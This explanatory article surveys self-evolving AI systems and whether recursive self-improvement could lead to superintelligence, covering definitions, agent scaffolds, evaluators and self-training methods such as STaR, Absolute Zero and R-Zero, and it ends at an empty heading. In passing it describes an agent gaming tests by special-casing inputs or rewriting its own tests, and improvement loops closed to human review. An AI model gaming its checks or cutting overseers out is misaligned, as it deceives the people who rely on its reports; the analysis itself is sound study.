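# Self-evolving AI systems as a route to superintelligence: definitions, arguments and limits

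## The parts of an AI system and what superintelligence means

A self-evolving AI system uses its own experience to make lasting changes to its weights, context, tools or structure so that it performs better later. Some researchers expect such systems to lead to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. Skeptics doubt that the process can run very far by itself, because a system also needs new information, a great deal of computing power and a way to measure improvement. To assess these views, one must know what an AI system consists of and which of its parts can change.

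### Models, weights and training

The core of most current systems is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system writes an email or a page of code by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the program again. The program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine how it responds to any input.

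The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training algorithm sets the weights automatically, adjusting them in response to the model's mistakes. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns from a huge and varied collection of text and other data. The model gives token x the probability p_θ(x | c) after the context c, where θ denotes all the weights. The algorithm then shifts θ slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

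Further training then prepares the model for use. One method is more imitation, on examples that people have picked. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score R, and the algorithm adjusts θ to make high-scoring answers more probable. The aim is to find the θ with the highest expected score, E[R]. The score may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Reinforcement learning is important for self-improvement because nobody has to supply the right answer, as long as there is some way to tell a better answer from a worse one.

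Using a trained model is called inference. It is separate from training and does not change the weights. The computing power it takes can vary, and reasoning models use more because they write out long intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits recent gains more to this extra computation and to better post-training than to larger models.

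Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it makes no sense to repeat pre-training just to add recent lessons. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that starts from the existing weights, is far cheaper. Some researchers have fine-tuned models with as few as 1,000 examples.

### From model to agent

A language model by itself turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. It becomes an agent through the scaffold around it, which consists of the prompt, the memory, the tools and the code that controls the whole system. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose engineers call the scaffold a "harness".

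The harness first assembles a prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may access, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

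The model's weights don't change between calls. Whatever the agent has found out is kept in the prompt, and the accumulated text is sent back to the model with each call. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it gets too long. A new session starts without any of this text, unless the scaffold has saved something to a file.

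### One bug, followed through

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent working on a bug in a solver for Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations where only whole-number solutions count. As one step, the solver sorts each equation into a type. One branch of the code classified any equation of degree above three whose coefficients were all 1 as "general_sum_even", without checking that the unknowns were all raised to the same power.

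An agent of this kind starts with the text of a bug report. The scaffold gives it commands to find files by name, search inside them, and open them, with at most 100 lines displayed at a time. In one example, after receiving the relevant lines of a 3,093-line file, the model wrote that the code needed to check that all powers are the same, and gave a command to replace lines 404 to 407 with a version that included this check. The scaffold checks every edit with a linter, which catches syntax errors. It discards an invalid edit and prompts the model for another. After a valid edit, it displays the changed lines, and the agent can then run tests or submit its work.

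All of this changes the file but not the agent. If the agent got a similar bug the next day, it would start with the same weights, prompt and commands. Every part of the agent could change, though, and the table gives an invented example for each.

| Part | In the bug-fixing agent | A lasting change to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the language model | Further training on runs that ended in a working fix |
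| Prompt | Instructions and a worked demonstration | A new instruction: before editing a condition, list the cases it lets through |
| Memory | The record of earlier steps, with older outputs cut to one line each | A saved note on where this solver sorts its equations |
| Tools | Commands for searching, viewing and editing | A new command that finds every place where the code sets an equation's type |
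| Controlling code | The loop that runs commands and returns their output | A rule that blocks submission until the tests have run |

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly the same parts. It defines an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}), where Γ is the controlling architecture, ψᵢ is an underlying model, Cᵢ is that model's context (prompt and memory) and Wᵢ is its tools. The index i distinguishes the models, since a system may link several.

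Changing the scaffold around a model can change its performance even when the weights stay the same. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks with two scaffolds. It solved 11 per cent of them with an ordinary command line and 18 per cent with their purpose-built commands. The design of those commands mattered a lot. When they swapped in a search tool that displayed matches one at a time, much as a human programmer's editor does, the result fell to 12 per cent, which was worse than with no special search tool at all (15.7 per cent). The agent tended to page through every match and use up its budget.

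Those scores are now out of date, but the comparison between scaffolds is still useful. More elaborate scaffolds don't always perform better. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists agents that use only a general command line. It also lists Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating, and performs competitively. Yang and colleagues arrived at their design by reading the agent's runs and systematically testing configurations, which is work that a self-evolving system does on itself.

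### The evaluator

So far nothing has shown that the edit to the Diophantine solver is correct. The linter checks only syntax, and although the reasoning that came with the edit sounds sensible, many sensible-sounding edits are wrong. The system therefore needs an evaluator, something that scores the result. For software, the usual evaluator is a set of tests, which are short programs that run the code on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

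Jimenez and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023), a widely used collection of such problems, from 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects. The best model at the time solved 1.96 per cent of them. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, the builders included tests only after running them and confirming that they failed before the original developer's fix and passed after it. An agent's patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and the tests then pass.

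The same tests can have different uses. An agent can run them in the middle of a task and try again if one fails. A developer can use the results as the score for reinforcement learning, so that they shape the model's weights. A person or program comparing two scaffolds can keep the one that passes more tests.

However, tests only cover the cases somebody wrote down. A patch that made an exception for exactly those equations would pass and leave the bug in place. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it searches its test runs for such gaming, partly with software, and that several human reviewers then check the suspicious runs. Some evaluators deserve more trust than tests, and others less. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, whereas a person or a second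 language model grading an essay offers no such guarantee.

### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", and does so "in virtually all domains of interest". A system that was only slightly better than good engineers, and only at engineering, would meet neither condition. Bostrom deliberately left open how such an intellect might be built and whether it would be conscious.

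Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compares superintelligence with "the best human brains in practically every field", explicitly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. There is no test suite for wisdom, which suggests why the evaluator is so contentious.

Parts of the technical literature use a much weaker definition of superintelligence than Bostrom's. In the introduction to their survey, Gao and colleagues describe superintelligent agents as performing "at or above human-level intelligence across a wide array of tasks", though they write "beyond human-level" in the abstract. Under the looser wording, a system that only equalled people at a wide range of tasks would qualify. Showing that self-evolving agents lead to superintelligence in this sense would therefore not show that they lead to it in Bostrom's. The far-reaching conclusions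 people draw from self-improvement require the stronger sense.

At the other extreme, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the machine with organisations. It reserves "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and be perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

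Behind these informal thresholds Genewein and colleagues place a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ runs over all computable tasks, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program describing the task, so simpler tasks weigh more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only for orientation. By this measure, intelligence is a continuum, and the point where superintelligence begins is a matter of convention.

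General superintelligence would be broader than the superhuman machines that already exist. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaZero later surpassed people at chess, shogi and Go. Bostrom calls such programs "domain-specific" superintelligence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a grid by Morris and colleagues that ranks systems by performance and generality. At the top level of performance, the grid lists AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow systems. It marks general systems at that level as "not yet achieved".

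Language models are general in scope but very uneven in skill. METR expects the length of task that AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, whether a system qualifies depends on its weakest domains, however high its average performance.

### AI in late 2026

General superintelligence in Bostrom's sense does not exist as of December 2026, but agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's tasks, which are tidier than most real work, are no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models. Since May, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours of human working time are unreliable. AI has also proved famous open conjectures. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20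 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

People still set most research directions. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge had been interested in the problem since student days and guided the search, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

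## What counts as a self-evolving system

People use "self-improvement" both for a chatbot that rereads its own draft and for a company whose AI helps build the next AI. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, so anyone who argues that self-improvement could lead to superintelligence has to specify which kind they mean. Several groups of researchers have tried to define these terms, and their definitions agree on the clear cases but differ on some very ordinary ones.

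### An agent that updates itself

Gao and colleagues start from the agent system Π, with its controlling architecture Γ, models ψᵢ, contexts Cᵢ and tools Wᵢ. The system works on a task T, which consists of an environment and a goal, such as a code repository and a bug to fix. The work leaves a trajectory τ, the sequence of everything the agent observed and did. Then comes feedback r, which may be a number or a piece of text. It can come from outside, like a test result, or from inside, like the model's own confidence in its answer. A self-evolving strategy f turns all this into a new agent system:

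f(Π, τ, r) = Π′ = (Γ′, {ψᵢ′}, {Cᵢ′}, {Wᵢ′})

The prime marks the version after the update. Some parts may stay the same. For example, if the bug-fixing agent saves a note on how the Diophantine solver sorts its equations, only the agent's context changes.

Over a sequence of tasks T₀ to Tₙ, the strategy produces a sequence of agents, Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ), where j is the number of the task. The utility U(Πⱼ, Tⱼ) is a score for how well version j does on task j. It may combine accuracy with other things, such as speed. The designer wants the strategy that makes the total as large as possible:

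max_f Σⱼ U(Πⱼ, Tⱼ), with j running from 0 to n

Suppose an agent works on ten similar bugs and fixes each with probability 0.4, so its expected number of fixes is 4. If it saves a note after the first bug that raises the probability to 0.6 for the other nine, the expected total becomes 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8. The formula scores each version of the agent on a task before the update that follows, so an update raises the total only if it helps with later tasks.

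The strategy f in the formula has no index j, so the same update rule applies after every task. An agent could keep getting better at fixing bugs without getting better at learning from them. In practice f may rely on the agent itself, for instance by having the model write its own notes, and then a better agent might write better notes. But the notation doesn't distinguish this case from one in which a program written by a person does all the updating.

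The formula alone would cover almost any training run, so Gao and colleagues add three conditions. First, the change must address the agent's own weaknesses and depend on experience, meaning the agent's own runs, data it generated or feedback from its environment. Second, the change must last and alter how the agent behaves, which rules out following an instruction temporarily. Third, the system must have some way to start its own learning, by exploring or reflecting, even if it also uses data that people collected in advance.

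Gao and colleagues set no minimum level of autonomy for a self-evolving system. Their range runs from "proto-evolution", such as repeatedly adjusting a prompt in response to feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses its own faults and reconfigures itself with no human help. They call full autonomy an aspiration. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) is far stricter and requires a system to pass five tests, one of which is that its loop runs without human intervention. By that standard, even an agent that learns a great deal is not self-evolving if its developers approve every update.

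*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines self-evolving agents as systems that adapt "while preserving safety and enhancing performance". It adds three laws, inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that rank safety above performance and performance above further evolution. Preserving safety is a sensible design goal, but making it part of the definition is awkward because an agent that rewrote itself into something dangerous would no longer count as self-evolving. Gao and colleagues require only that a change aims at better performance, so their definition can include updates that fail or do harm.

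### What improves, and who checks it

A definition of this kind sorts systems into members and non-members. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, were more interested in the differences among the members. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found a thicket of labels (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) that cut across very different ambitions. In their replacement, one axis is what the system improves:

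| What improves | What this could mean for the bug-fixing agent | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | It revises a patch, or saves a note for next time | 393 |
| Policy, through training | Its weights change after training on its own successful fixes | 340 |
| The evaluator | It writes better tests for judging patches | 318 |
| The research process | It runs experiments on new ways to train coding models | 139 |

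The remaining 60 papers concern theory, limits and safety.

The other axis is loop closure, or who or what validates the improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, the system improves using an automatic signal, such as a test result, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

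Almost all the papers fall in the middle position, with a human on the loop. Closed loops are rare in every column. The exact proportions are only a rough guide, since the searches shaped the sample and a single annotator classified it, largely with keyword rules. Chen and colleagues also point out that the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders see only what the companies publish. Some closed loops may therefore be missing from the sample.

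Chen and colleagues use these axes to draw their main distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, while the open-ended kind also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. An agent that rewrites a patch until a given set of tests passes is bounded. Its improvement ends when every test passes, and anyone can check how many do. If the agent may also rewrite the tests, its score can keep rising while the software stays the same or gets worse. But it might also discover that the old tests were poor and write better ones, which is why people find open-ended self-improvement both attractive and alarming.

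Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes leave something out. Both take the objective as given, so a system could improve steadily, under honest supervision, at something no longer worth doing. The grid also doesn't show when the same system has made several kinds of improvement. A system that improved its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods would appear as three separate entries, although the fact that one system did all three would matter most for the superintelligence argument.

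### From feedback loop to intelligence explosion

None of this specifies how fast anything improves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover most technologies in history, while others use it to mean full automation or acceleration. The paper therefore defines four narrower terms.

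A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs. AI has had such loops for a long time. *R&D automatability* means that AI can, by itself, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, even if people still do the work, for instance because regulation requires it. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An *intelligence explosion* means that capability goes to infinity in finite time.

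These terms are easy to confuse, and a little arithmetic shows how the last two differ. Suppose AI capability doubles every year while outside inputs stay constant. This growth isn't accelerating in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues, who require the growth rate itself to rise. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year, the next half a year, then a third, then a quarter. The growth rate rises forever, so this is self-sustaining acceleration. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no limit, so capability is still finite on every future date. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and capability reaches infinity after two years. Only this last case is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a real process could follow such a curve only for a limited time, though that might be long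 enough to matter.

Automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, even a fully automated laboratory will slow down. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, which depends on measured quantities rather than definitions.

Companies building these systems tend to describe progress in terms of autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the company's work into stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote all the code and documents. From 2023 to 2025, they copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. In the "today" stage, agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, called "closing the loop" and dated "20XX?", agents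 build and train models, and Claude continuously improves future versions of Claude. The essay reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and it says that Anthropic isn't there yet.

Chen and colleagues place most of the research literature in the stages of coding agents and autonomous agents, with a few papers on automated research near the border of the last stage. The stages are a useful vocabulary, but they describe who does the work, not how much it achieves. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the two as autonomy and effectiveness. An AI could run the whole improvement process without humans and still produce successors that are barely better than itself.

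### Five hard cases

An agent may draft a patch, notice a mistake, correct it and then forget the episode. Chen and colleagues include such revision in their survey as improvement in deployment, while noting that its gains are lost when the episode ends. Gao and colleagues require changes to last, which should rule it out. But later in their survey they count adaptation within a single task as self-evolution, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. One of their examples adjusts a model's weights for a difficult problem and then resets them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) more helpfully calls changes that an agent doesn't keep "local improvement" and separates them from adaptation that persists into later sessions. A route to superintelligence needs persistent changes, because only those can build on one another.

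A chatbot that stores notes between conversations changes in a lasting way. Its weights stay the same, but the notes enter later prompts and affect later answers. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws the border at about this point, excluding ChatGPT as a static agent but including agents with curated memories, such as Reflexion and ExpeL. The content of the notes matters too. If a user tells the chatbot to remember that she is vegetarian, its answers will suit her better, but it hasn't initiated any learning or corrected a weakness of its own. If it works out from complaints that it keeps misreading oven temperatures, and saves a warning to itself, it meets every condition that Gao and colleagues set. They apply those conditions leniently, since their list of self-evolving methods includes Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and adds them to a memory.

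In ordinary distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a larger one. This permanently changes the student's weights and improves its performance, but Gao and colleagues exclude it because the training data would be the same whatever the student had done before. A newer variant, on-policy self-distillation, comes closer. The student answers first, then a copy with the same weights but extra information, such as a reference solution, acts as the teacher. Training moves the student towards the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token of the student's answer. The data therefore depend on the student's own attempts, and Chen and colleagues regard this as the most closed training loop in routine use. It meets the condition on experience, but it's doubtful whether it meets the one on self-initiated learning, because a person usually decides when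 to run it.

An agent that edits its own code can easily count as self-evolving. To decide whether it is also recursive, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A new search command that helps only with bugs in customers' code would fail this test, but it would pass if the agent also used it to find faults in its own code.

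In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe a three-level scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, which need not improve performance. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code and perform no better. The next level is "weak" recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework, and the highest is "strong" recursive self-improvement, which raises the capacity to improve. Zhang and colleagues judge that virtually all current systems are weak and that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

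Self-editing agents also do not fit cleanly into either bounded or open-ended improvement. They change the process by which they improve, as open-ended systems do, but they typically keep an edit only if the new version scores better on a fixed benchmark, and this outside evaluator makes them bounded. Recursion and boundedness are therefore better treated as separate properties, because a benchmark can still limit how far a recursive system improves.

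The final case is a company whose AI writes most of its code. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. That figure counts lines of code rather than improvements. People still choose the important goals, and they review so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Much of the code also doesn't change the copy of Claude that wrote it, so if the system is defined as that copy, it hardly evolves.

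The system can also be defined as the whole company, whose staff, models, tests and computers together produce a better model, which then helps with the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this wider definition and argues that recursive improvement can run through a distributed arrangement of AI agents, people, evaluators and infrastructure. It cautions that more participation by AI doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained improvement, and that anyone who claims the process is autonomous must specify how much people are involved, and where. Anthropic clearly has a feedback loop in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues, but so does a chip company that designs its next processor on computers containing its last one.

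### Where the self ends

The answer to the company case depended almost entirely on where one drew the system's boundary. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turns this into an objection to the whole idea by asking what the "self" is. Salvaggio builds on a remark by Chen and colleagues that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. Somebody has to install that signal for a particular task, and the loop is only as good as the replacement. The system looks very capable if it includes the people who choose the tasks and build the tests, but much of that capability comes from outside the model.

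Salvaggio also expects a fully enclosed loop to degenerate, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. Today's agents are often copies of one trained model, so they bring little variety to each other. The prediction that closed loops degenerate could be false even if the complaint about the word is right.

The complaint applies most strongly to Anthropic's final stage, in which Claude trains a new Claude. The new model shares the old one's name and maker but has different weights, and perhaps a different architecture. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes two versions. In the "easy" version, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" version, an AI modifies itself and keeps its memories and goals. Closing the loop requires only the easy version, in which the word "self" is used loosely.

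Gao and colleagues do better because they state what the self is: the agent system Π, with its four kinds of parts. But the strategy f and the feedback r may both come from outside Π, so their definition identifies what changes but not how much of the change the system makes itself. Chen and colleagues partly fill this gap with their two axes, which record who validates each improvement. Zhang and colleagues go further by tying the requirements to the boundary of the "computational unit undergoing improvement". To modify itself completely, this unit needs a good enough description of how it is built and the ability to change that description. A language model's description of itself would have to cover its weights and the machinery that runs them. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have such complete access to themselves.

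Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining self-sustaining acceleration for AI capabilities as a whole. They separate AI's own contribution from outside inputs such as human labour and training compute, and check whether progress still speeds up when the outside inputs are held constant. This test doesn't require deciding whether Claude's successor counts as the same system. Good's original argument doesn't require it either, since the machines that design better machines can be different each time.

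## Systems that change their own weights

A model can train on answers it wrote itself, provided an evaluator picks out the better ones. The updated model then writes the next batch, and the loop repeats. In the earliest loops, people supplied all the questions and answers. In later ones, the model does some of that work, with mixed results.

### Learning from correct answers

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with a six-billion-weight model called GPT-J, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of written-out reasoning. GPT-J wrote reasoning and an answer for each question. A program discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the rest. The improved model then wrote the next set of attempts, and the cycle repeated until the scores stopped rising. Each round of training restarted from the original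 GPT-J to avoid fitting the examples too closely, so the rounds built on one another only through the training data, which improved as the model that wrote it improved.

One test used multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J at first got 36.6 per cent of them right. If it did equally well on the 9,741 training questions, the first round gave it about 3,600 pieces of reasoning to train on and none from the other 6,100 or so questions. This process stalls when the model stops solving new questions, so Zelikman and colleagues also gave it the right answer as a hint on questions it had failed. For example, if the model is told that "grocery cart" is the answer to a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, it can reason backwards from that answer. The reasoning is then added to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

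The final model scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for GPT-J trained on the answers alone and 73.0 per cent for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On addition, GPT-J improved over 16 rounds from under 1 per cent on two-digit sums to 89.5 per cent on sums of up to five digits. The starting model has to get some answers right, though, and the loop never started with the older GPT-2.

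STaR's filter checks only the final answer. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck also goes into the training data. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often damages a model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right. STaR also needs people to supply every question and its answer.

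### When the model marks its own work

Many requests have no answer key. For these, developers usually train a separate model on human preferences and use it to score responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, objected that human performance may limit such a scorer, and that the scorer stays frozen while the main model improves. They instead had the main model score its own responses. It writes several responses to a request and scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring of two responses more probable relative to the lower-scoring one.

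*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the scoring instructions, which allow up to five points. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. Suppose a user asks why her bread doesn't rise. The model might give four points to a response about dead yeast and cold dough and one point to a list of famous breads, and it would then train on that pair. But none of the first three criteria mentions truth, so a well-organised wrong explanation could earn all three points.

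Yuan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 70B for three rounds. The resulting model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. It also became a better judge, which is more interesting for self-improvement because a better judge can provide better training data in the next round. However, AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge, and the two judges may favor the same kinds of answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, where a plausible answer can easily be wrong.

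### Inventing problems that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose and solve problems, with a Python interpreter as the evaluator. Each problem consists of a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). The model proposes the program and the input, and Python computes the output, so the model never has to supply the correct answer. The program must run without errors and avoid certain risky software packages. It must also give the same output on two runs, which filters out most programs that depend on chance.

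Suppose the model proposes a program that sums the squares of the even numbers in a list, with the input [1, 2, 3, 4]. Python returns 4 + 16 = 20. The program and input can become a deduction task, in which the solver predicts the output. In an abduction task, the solver sees the program and the output 20 and looks for an input. The answer [2, 4] is also correct, since Python only checks that the program returns 20. In an induction task, the solver sees a few inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on examples it hasn't seen.

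The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and 0 otherwise

If the solver attempts the deduction task eight times and gets 20 twice, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is zero if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. It is highest, at 0.875, when only one attempt succeeds, so the rule most favours the hardest problems that the solver manages at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

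The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The algorithm then converts each reward r into an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that type of task and that role. Suppose the eight attempts were the only deduction answers in the batch and all were properly formatted. Then μ = −0.125 and σ ≈ 0.65, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It also uses the proposer's rewards to adjust the same weights, and then the next round begins.

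Zhao and colleagues supplied only one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest of its training problems itself. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion weights, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on code. Its final average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of its size trained on problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, with versions of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. After 200 updates, the two larger versions were still improving on tasks like those in training, while the smallest had levelled off. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points and sometimes produced disturbing chains of thought, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

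The answers used for checking stay reliable as the problems get harder, because Python runs hard programs as reliably as easy ones. However, every problem has to be a program. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the underlying models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

### Inventing problems without a checker

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attempts to train a model without the interpreter. It alternately trains two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct.

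Let p̂ be the share of the ten attempts that agree with the most common answer. The Challenger's reward is:

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − c/B)

Here B is the number of problems in the batch and c is the size of the group of similar problems that includes this one. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree, and the last term discourages the Challenger from writing the same problem repeatedly. Suppose six of ten attempts give 42. Then p̂ = 0.6, and the first part of the reward is 0.8. If the problem is one of eight near-duplicates in a batch of 128, the reward drops by 8/128 to about 0.74.

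After five training steps of this kind, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. Huang and colleagues keep those on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree, so this problem stays, with 42 as its official answer. The Solver then trains for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the official one and 0 for any other.

But suppose the true answer is 45. In training, the Solver answers 42 three times and 45 twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The wrong answers get an advantage of +0.82 and the correct ones −1.22, so the Solver becomes less likely to solve the problem. Majority voting produces good training labels only when the Solver gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer.

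To see how often this went wrong, Huang and colleagues had two stronger models check samples of the official answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights.

| Rounds completed | Average mathematics score | Official answers correct, according to GPT-4o | Official answers correct, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.58 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.06 | 79% | 71.0% |
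| 2 | 48.44 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.07 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | – | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth round undid more than a third of it. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round. The gains carried over to other subjects, and the 4B model's average on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2. The same model also scored 2.35 points higher on human-labelled problems when it went through R-Zero before ordinary training than with ordinary training alone.

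The GPT-4o and Gemini estimates for the third round differ by 14 points, so the exact error rate is uncertain, but both show a steep decline in accuracy. The problems did get harder, as the first-round Solver scored 59 per cent on first-round problems and 47 per cent on third-round ones. In a VentureBeat article, Huang acknowledged that the falling accuracy is a fundamental problem for this approach and called the work a "proof of concept".

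But wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline when 70.6 per cent of its official answers were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect model collapse, in which a model that trains on its own output loses variety. They also had a single model both write and solve the problems. That model peaked after one round, and the accuracy of its official answers fell from 63.4 to 32.6 per cent by the third. Absolute Zero also uses a single model but doesn't show this pattern, which suggests that combining the roles does more harm when nothing outside the model checks the answers.

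Chen and colleagues also find across the literature that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they can't. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to extend self-training to those harder-to-check areas by adding a judge that trains alongside the other two roles.

### Writing its own training data

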